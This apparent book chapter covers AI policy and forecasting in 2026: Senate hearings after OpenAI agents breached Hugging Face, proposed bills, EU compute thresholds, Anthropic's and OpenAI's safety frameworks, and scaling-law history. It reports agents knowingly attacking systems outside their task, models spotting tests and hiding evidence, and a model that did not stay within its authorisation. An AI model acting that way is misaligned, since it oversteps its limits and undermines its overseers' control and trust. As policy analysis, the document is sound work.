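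### A forecast joined to an incident

Two weeks later Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) opens by saying that policymakers need reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems", although Painter's organisation is best known for a trend line.

Kokotajlo (2026) gave the senators a forecast, but he built it around the breach. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told them that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both are trying to automate the rest of AI research. He guessed that they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028.

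He then used the breach to describe what that would mean. About a thousand agents, calling themselves the Swarm, had attacked Hugging Face. Companies with automated research would run swarms of several hundred thousand, and the people nominally in charge would depend on explanations written by AI to know what was going on. The agents in July had known that the attack was outside their assigned task. They had also had some safety training and reasonable-looking scores on tests of how well they followed their developers' intentions.

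Kokotajlo argued that such behaviour will become harder to spot because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less readable, and they are getting better at hacking, which would help them hide the evidence. He feared that if the same thing happened in a year or two with far more capable systems, "we may not notice until it is too late".

Kokotajlo's 50% was his estimate of $P(C)$, the chance that the capability arrives. He offered the breach as evidence about $P(H \mid C)$, the chance of harm if it does. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate had differed widely on that second probability. In the breach, agents did something they knew was out of bounds, despite training meant to prevent it, so senators no longer had to rely on a theoretical argument that AI systems might do this.

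She still had to judge how much one breach reveals about the risk of catastrophe. The agents were trying to do well on a test, people found out what they had done, and nobody died. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that companies need better security around their evaluations. Kokotajlo answers that people might not find out next time, but that is another forecast, and the breach only partly supports it.

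He asked for much more openness, because OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on its premises. He also asked that the government make companies use less of their computing power for AI research. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs that way, and suggested 10% as an example. That would cut the computing power for research to about a fifth of its present level and raise the share left for customers and everything else from about 50% to 90%.

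According to Liu, the prospect of AI systems building their successors led the senators to debate China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Only Ruben Gallego challenged the premise, asking why a country that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy".

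The breach led to a different debate, over who should pay when AI agents cause damage. Hawley compared AI to any other product and wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this position put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Lawmakers can support liability without agreeing on what AI will be able to do in 2028. Liability also doesn't require the US to slow down, though companies might do so to avoid being sued. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

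### The White House accord

Trump and Johnson met privately with AI executives the day before the hearing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the president that states that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and sets out layers of internal controls and outside audits.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at the hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Still, this was a noticeable change for a president who, two weeks earlier, had said that AI needed no guardrail except himself. It's hard to say what produced the change. The breach, the election and the executives' own wish for a common standard could each have played a part, as could the fact that an accord without penalties is easy to agree to.

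The administration then went a little further. On 3 October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies must own their risks and that the US would propose a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Stan (2026) covered the same interview under the headline *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. Bessent could dismiss the predictions and still want a warning system because AI incidents had already happened.

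### Wang's warning

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people's choices over the next year would have great consequences. He was reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic who said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had yet checked the proof, as Giella (2026) notes in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Wang argued that AI could soon automate AI research, because that research demands less intellect than such a proof. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits.

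Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry. Common Dreams also quotes Sanders, who called the warning "scary stuff" and repeated his demands for a pause and a ban. Sanders had introduced a bill for both in September, so Wang's warning hadn't changed his mind. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist, wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving.

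Will Fithian, the statistician who had refitted METR's data, agreed with much of Wang's post but noticed that Wang never said in it that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Wang kept running the laboratory, and ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he answered criticism the next day by pointing to the accord and to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months.

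### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, a voter angry about her electricity bill could have answered yes without ever having thought about losing control of AI.

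The proposals became more specific after the election. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its chairs. By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had compared three bills that would each create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Sorting these and the earlier proposals by the problem each would address shows that lawmakers were responding to much more than the breach.

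| Proposal | Main measures | Problem it addresses most directly |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut models down | Agents that get out, as in July |
| Hawley's liability bill | Companies pay for reckless design | Damage like that in July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause | Systems that nobody has built |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before a model's release | Dangerous products |
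| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluation, incident reports, audits of self-improving AI | July's breach and future systems |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government testers inside companies, liability, limits on how fast capabilities grow | July's breach and future systems |

A requirement to license models before release would not by itself have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a model OpenAI had not released. The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use, and Hashim and colleagues think it could let the regulator forbid fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, four months before the date in Kokotajlo's testimony. By November 2026, Kokotajlo expected automated research sooner than that.

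None of these was law. As of 4 December the federal government had adopted no binding safety rules for the most advanced models, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress about what such rules should contain. Leading developers had voluntarily joined an accord under which the White House told them to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, still hoped to pass a lighter bill before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would set up a federal centre to write and test safety standards, with funding of \$100m a year.

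The new majority won't be able to override a Trump veto on its own. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The US government moved quickly when the subject was China. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a former executive at one of Nvidia's large customers of working for China. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and a week after that it put the customer on its export blacklist. More than four months after the breach, there was still no comparable rule on AI safety. The department could act quickly on chips partly because it already had power over exports and needed no vote in Congress.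 Many Republicans also supported tighter chip controls, including Johnson, who had warned against hurrying to regulate AI.

### Incidents, forecasts or insiders

The dates support the view that governments acted mainly because of incidents. Lieu and Moran proposed a law before Coxon said anything, Hawley cited the breach as his reason for investigating, and the shutdown and liability proposals closely fit what happened in July. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* argues that the breach turned a theoretical debate into a practical one, because a government can limit what agents are allowed to do without first settling whether they are superintelligent.

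The much larger reaction came only after 8 September, though, which suggests the insiders mattered. Someone who gives up valuable shares to issue a warning is harder to accuse of hype than a company with a product to sell. But Congress had been in recess, which may explain some of the delay. More news about the breach also came out in the meantime. By 10 September, Anthropic and Meta had reported breaches by their own agents, and Reuters had found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate.

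A prominent person's reputation had not been enough to move governments before. Hinton was at least as eminent when he left Google in 2023, and Kokotajlo had also resigned from a leading company over its conduct. Yet according to Transformer, it was still unthinkable in early 2025 for members of Congress to raise loss of control of AI in public. The warnings reached a much bigger audience after a real breach, although by then the models were also more capable and more insiders were speaking up.

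It is harder to test whether earlier forecasts helped people in Washington make sense of the breach, because all of them had already heard some. Delangue's reaction shows that a person can see the same events as ordinary hacking. The bills also offer some evidence. Part of the SAFE AI Act is about limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. A break-in at one company doesn't obviously suggest such a limit, so whoever drafted that part was probably thinking about where AI capabilities are heading. They could have got the idea from forecasters like Kokotajlo, or from Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had all just called for a slower pace.

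The sequence of events rules out the claim that lawmakers needed Coxon before they would propose anything, and it counts against the idea that an eminent insider is enough. It can't show how much of the September reaction was due to the breach and how much to the warnings, and there may be no correct way to divide it. Suppose that, out of 100 members, none would have called for urgent action without either, 10 would have done so after the breach alone, 10 after the warnings alone, and 50 after both. Removing either the breach or the warnings would then eliminate 40 of the 50 calls. Each would seem to account for 80% of the reaction, for a total of 160%.

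## Laws and company policies that tie duties to forecasts or measured capability

By December 2026, Congress had heard months of forecasts and warnings about AI without passing a binding safety law, and people renewed the argument about whether the danger was real yet with each new model. A rule written in advance can settle part of that argument early. Legislators or company leaders decide what must happen if an AI system reaches a specified level of capability, and when a system gets close, their staff only have to check whether it has reached that level. Somebody still has to persuade the people who write the rule, but they need only accept that the capability might arrive, and they can agree to duties that require little until it does.

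Such a rule works like Dafoe's plan to start on AI policy once a machine won at Go, and it has the weakness Koehler saw in that plan. As AI approaches the threshold, people can decide that it was set in the wrong place.

| What triggers the duty | When the duty can start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training ends | It is only a rough guide to what the model can do |
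| A developer's own forecast | Before the model exists | The developer has an interest in the answer |
| A measured capability | Once tests detect it | Test results may come late or be unclear |

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, which took effect in August 2025, regulators presume that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). The developer must then assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

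A developer can work out the total before training starts. Researchers usually estimate it as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it would need $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and be over it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, expect developers to know in advance that they will cross the line, because training takes so much planning. Nobody has to believe a forecast for the duty to apply.

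The threshold mostly determines who has to make the case about a model's risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities don't present one. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. Because of the presumption, a regulator doesn't have to prove that a model above the threshold is dangerous before the duties apply.

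A fixed threshold soon goes out of date, though. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a run that was among the largest when the law passed will be one sixty-fourth the size of the largest three years later. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass $10^{25}$ within a few years. Better algorithms also make the threshold miss capable models, because they let a model trained below it do what once took much more computing power. The Act's recitals, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, address both problems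 by calling for regular adjustments to the threshold and for capability benchmarks to supplement it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a computing power threshold, but sets it at $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's. Its main duties fall on companies that also have more than \$500m in annual revenue. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, those runs would reach New York's threshold about 20 months after the EU's. The revenue test exempts small firms and universities from the main duties, including any small firm with a dangerous model.

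### What the EU code asks developers to forecast

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter must write a forecast, and the chapter specifies in unusual detail what the forecast must cover.

A signatory must first divide each major risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. For each risk, it must then give a reasonable estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

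Suppose a company defines four tiers of cyberattack capability and its best model has reached the second. The company might report a 20% chance that its models will exceed that tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year, assuming its next training run goes ahead as planned. It doesn't have to predict what its competitors will build, when AGI will arrive, or how likely a catastrophe is by some date.

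The European Commission's chapter includes several other duties to look ahead.

| Where the duty applies | What the company must look at | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | When it will exceed its highest tier so far | No fixed limit |
| Review of the framework | How it expects to develop, sell and use its models | 12 months |
| Report on each model | How it will develop the model further, and how later versions may differ | Six months for the development plans |
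| Decision to proceed | Whether the risk will foreseeably become unacceptable | "Soon", without a definition |

Under the last of these, if a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it has to take measures to keep them acceptable before it goes any further. A company that expects to reach the next tier in three months, for example, has to say so and outline the safeguards it would need, but that forecast alone doesn't oblige it to slow down.

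Companies also have some room to choose convenient forecasts. They define their own tiers, so a company that makes each tier very wide can honestly forecast that the next one is far away. A late date attracts less attention from regulators than an early one. The duty to justify each estimate limits this freedom. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that follow the code, includes a section for these timelines. Regulators could also compare old forecasts with what happened, because signatories must send their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office.

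It is uncertain whether anyone at the AI Office will make the comparison. The experts who led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit. Without one, a forecast that a company was required to write and submit can still fail at the first of the four links described earlier.

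### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were mostly chatbots. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

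Anthropic's policy did lead to some action. Anthropic (2026) reports that complying with it meant building better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. In May 2025 the company activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3. It has also applied safeguards when it wasn't sure a model had crossed the threshold. Within months of the policy's first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies.

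Anthropic had also hoped that if a model reached one of the thresholds, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. By its own account, this mostly failed because the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

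A measured threshold can leave people as uncertain as a forecast does. An outsider who rejects a prediction that AI will help people make weapons can just as easily reject a test that the AI company itself finds inconclusive.

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. Its main reason, given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It adds that a single company may be unable to put some of the safeguards for later levels in place, and cites a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not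 possible". In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its forecast that competitors wouldn't be as careful led it to withdraw the promise it had made because it forecast dangerous capabilities.

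Critics replied that the promise was supposed to hold under that very pressure. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and many expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside the company, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

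That defence may clear Anthropic of breaking its word, but it also supports most of the critics' practical point. If a company can withdraw a promise when its competitors don't follow, governments can't rely on the promise in a close race. But Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards, so the broader claim that such promises are worthless is too strong.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's new policy makes narrower promises to delay, which depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly meaning AI that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

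| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
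| Neither of these | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row covers the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. It also covers cases in which Anthropic doesn't know enough about its competitors, which it expects to happen often.

Even the promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead can lapse before the company finishes making its case for safety. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed six months to make that case, competitors would catch up two months before it finished. The promise would lapse unless those competitors had strong protections of their own.

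The threshold is also hard to apply. A dramatic acceleration means that the company's AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is almost exactly at the threshold, and the range that Lorica gives for it extends both above and below.

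OpenAI would need much more evidence to reach its highest level for the same danger. One of its tests is whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. A twofold acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. A legislator who heard that only one of the companies had reached its threshold could easily misjudge which was further ahead.

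### Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company also promised extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will become Critical.

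On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and allowed the rest to continue. Under the framework, OpenAI could resume the paused work once it had specified suitable safeguards, but it also had to reduce the risk enough during development.

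The slowdown is hard to attribute to the framework because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives reasons for most of the measures, which helps separate the framework's effect from that of the break-in.

| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Pausing model runs in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet | The breach |
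| A two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models | Mainly the breach, with Astra adding urgency |
| The strictest security for all work on Astra | Astra's possible Critical level |
| Monitoring Astra whenever it used tools | Astra's possible Critical level |

The monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checked. A company with no framework might well have paused training after such an embarrassing breach, but it would have been less likely to announce that a model might be dangerous before release and put special rules on it overnight.

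OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed a Critical rating for Astra, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. These conclusions came 25 days after OpenAI's first public warning.

OpenAI restricted the release more than it otherwise would have. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity, and a programme for defenders would get access later. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse more requests. When it tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have stopped the rest.

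Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity. Someone using ChatGPT might have to review an action before Astra continued, while a task running through another company's software would stop.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI knew roughly which capability to worry about three years ahead, but it had not finished the new rules when that capability arrived.

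### A release stopped by behaviour

In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Astra had reached the highest capability level in the framework, and OpenAI still released it with restrictions. Its successor's problem was alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Alignment is one possible safeguard under the framework, so a bad alignment result can be a reason to withhold a model regardless of its capability. Extrapolating capability would not have predicted this problem. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet. In a simulated version of the evaluation that led to the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests,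 while Astra had done so in none.

Shelving a planned release while competitors are close is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so counts against the view that AI companies will never let safety interfere much with business, though another breach would have been expensive too.

### When competitors are close

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

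OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it has good evidence that a competitor is careless. Anthropic is committed to a delay only if it has good evidence that its competitors are behind or being careful. When neither company knows much about its competitors, which is common, only OpenAI's promise applies.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, while Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be required if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI had more reason to slow down, whatever its policy required, because it had just suffered a serious breach and had a model it thought might be Critical. The difference between the companies' responses therefore shouldn't be attributed to their policies.

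Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but whether a company kept a promise seems to have depended a good deal on how much the promise would set it back. Anthropic described the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, and OpenAI judged Astra ready for release in less than a month. Both companies kept these smaller promises with competitors close behind. Anthropic's promise to pause could have stopped its work until it developed safeguards that nobody yet knew how to build, and the company withdrew the promise before it could require a pause. I therefore expect a company to keep a promise that delays it by weeks, but I wouldn't count on it to keep one that could make it lose its place among the leaders unless competitors had to stop as well.

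A law could make all the companies stop, and no company can rewrite a law by itself. But legislators have found it easiest to base thresholds on computing power, which is a poor measure of danger. Capability thresholds measure danger better, but applying them takes judgement, and for now the companies mostly make those judgements themselves. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on whether a model is Critical, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. Even under the EU code, each company decides where its own tiers begin.

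## How forecasting, safety research and capability research are connected inside AI companies

AI companies measured AI progress for years before they wrote capability thresholds. At OpenAI in 2020, the Foresight team did this work, and the company counted it among its safety teams. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that most of the team were former physicists who wanted to understand machine learning, in a field focused mostly on improving scores. Paul Christiano led another safety team, Reflection, which studied how AI systems can learn from human feedback.

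The Foresight team wrote for politicians, people in industry, and researchers planning their own work. Measurements that help politicians understand how fast AI is improving can also help engineers improve it faster.

### What the Foresight team measured

The estimate of a 300,000-fold rise in computing power comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), whose main chart is titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Hernandez and his colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations were used to train well-known AI systems, either by counting them directly or by working from the number of chips and days of training. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

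OpenAI concluded that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start work on safety and misuse immediately. But when it later added older data to its analysis, it suggested that policymakers consider increasing funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming expensive. A legislator who believed the forecast could have followed this advice without doing anything for safety.

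In Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), Hernandez attributed a factor of about 8 in the rise in training compute to cheaper hardware and a factor of about 37,000 to higher spending. The charted growth therefore came mostly from companies deciding to spend more. Extrapolating it meant predicting the decisions of people who could read the forecast, and an executive who learned that the largest training runs were growing tenfold a year had a reason to spend more too.

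The trend has since slowed but not stopped. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over six years, that is an increase of about 16,000 times, compared with a million times if it had grown tenfold a year. OpenAI had warned only against being confident that the trend would end soon, and that warning was correct.

The team's second measurement was of algorithmic efficiency. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet as their baseline, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the boom in neural networks. They trained later designs until each matched AlexNet's accuracy and counted the operations needed. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. The figure in the podcast with Hernandez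 was 25 times, which matches the paper's previous best design. Multiplying 25 by 300,000 gives 7.5 million, the paper's estimate of how much effective training compute grew between 2012 and 2018.

The 44-fold gain is not a very robust figure because it depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its creators had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain.

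Regulators and companies can both use this result. If the same rate applied to language models, a model that takes $10^{25}$ operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in four years, well below the EU's threshold. The same reduction would save companies money on training.

OpenAI's policy staff tried to interest governments in tracking AI progress. Jack Clark, then the company's head of policy, argued that doing so would give governments better information and useful contacts in industry. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that his team tried to produce good examples for officials to copy and answered the policy staff's technical questions. He didn't say which findings Clark and Greg Brockman had presented when they testified to Congress. Britain's AI Security Institute now does much of what Clark wanted, but Sunak set it up after ChatGPT's release, and we can't tell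 whether OpenAI's charts influenced that decision.

### Scaling laws as building instructions

The scaling laws came from the same group of people. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell smoothly as they added computing power. With ten times as much, well spent, the loss falls by about 11%. They also worked out how to spend it. If $C$ is the computing power, the best model size $N$ and amount of training data $D$ grow roughly as

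$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

A company with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text.

Scaling laws are forecasts, but companies can also use them to decide what to build and to estimate the return. Before 2020, a company that spent millions of dollars on one enormous model risked getting nothing for its money. The scaling laws let companies predict at least the model's loss, which measures its prediction error. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the advice to favour size led to the development of large models such as GPT-3.

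OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after the scaling-laws paper. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the paper. Nobody could have read the paper and then built GPT-3 from scratch in that time. Tom Brown, who wrote the efficiency paper with Hernandez, also co-wrote the scaling-laws paper and was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, so some of the same people were forecasting the gains from larger models and building those models.

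Another of the Foresight team's papers was similarly useful. It identified a quantity that researchers can measure on any machine-learning task to predict how many computers can usefully work on the training at once. This may help someone forecast AI progress, but it more directly helps someone who is about to buy computers for training.

The earlier scaling law was wrong in one important respect, and for two years everyone who followed it wasted computing power. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that companies were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Hernandez told Clearer Thinking that correcting this made possible a three- or fourfold gain in efficiency. If the computing power used in training grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the industry needs eight to ten months of building larger training runs to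 gain as much. A better scaling law can therefore speed up capability considerably.

### Whether safety-minded staff sped up the race

The journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* portrays both people who feared catastrophe and people who expected abundance as driving OpenAI's race to build larger models. The papers partly support this. Dario Amodei, well known for warning about AI, worked on *AI and compute* and guided the scaling-laws project throughout. He later founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, with several of his co-authors, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown.

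Hernandez's own story also fits this pattern. He was helping Open Philanthropy staff make forecasts when Holden Karnofsky told him that forecasters could do the most good by forecasting AI progress. He described a later talk by Karnofsky as the closest he would get to the film scene where the hero receives the call. Karnofsky, whom he trusted, had persuaded him to work on AI for the good of the world, and that work included a chart that could encourage companies to spend more.

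It's much harder to show that the race would have been slower without these people. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year for several years before OpenAI published the trend. Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had reported in 2017 that errors fall predictably as models and datasets grow, and a Google team had published the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses. Somebody would probably have built a very large language model within a few years anyway. But the safety-minded staff could still have brought it forward by a year or two, which would matter a lot if safeguards take a long time to build.

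Anthropic gave the usual reply in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement of its strategy. It argued that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, because the most serious problems may appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large models. This is at least partly right, since a model must be able to notice that it is being tested before researchers can study how it behaves when it does.

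But researchers can get access to a model without building it. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested leading models that they didn't train, and METR has studied Anthropic's internal data. Outsiders need the companies' permission, however, and see less than employees do. The reply is therefore a clearer argument for having safety researchers inside leading companies, or with similar access, than for starting another leading company.

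People at these companies have become more careful about what they publish. In 2018 OpenAI put its chart online. When Clearer Thinking's host asked Hernandez in 2023 whether AI companies would run out of training data, he said it was hard to speculate about because solving that bottleneck would be "worth a lot in terms of capabilities". McCandlish gave much the same reason for Anthropic's redactions in November 2026.

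### Human feedback as safety and as a product

Koehler asked Hernandez whether safety research is really separate from capability research, since some people argue that a system is less capable to the extent that it is unsafe. Hernandez thought of it as a question of how much effort a developer puts into each property it wants. A developer may want a system to be cheap, capable and safe, and putting more effort into safety makes the system more likely to be safe. He didn't think anyone could separate the two much further than that. He thought his own field, forecasting, contributed to both, because a company that can predict what its models will do is safer and more capable.

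A problem with this answer is that researchers' effort shows what they were aiming for, not what they achieved. The best-known example is training with human feedback, which Christiano's team worked on.

In this kind of training, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

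$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores two points higher than B, for example, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. Because the score measures only how much people prefer an answer, the same training makes the chatbot safer when they prefer a refusal to explain how to poison someone, and more useful when they prefer code that works.

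The method began as safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. Five years later, OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT.

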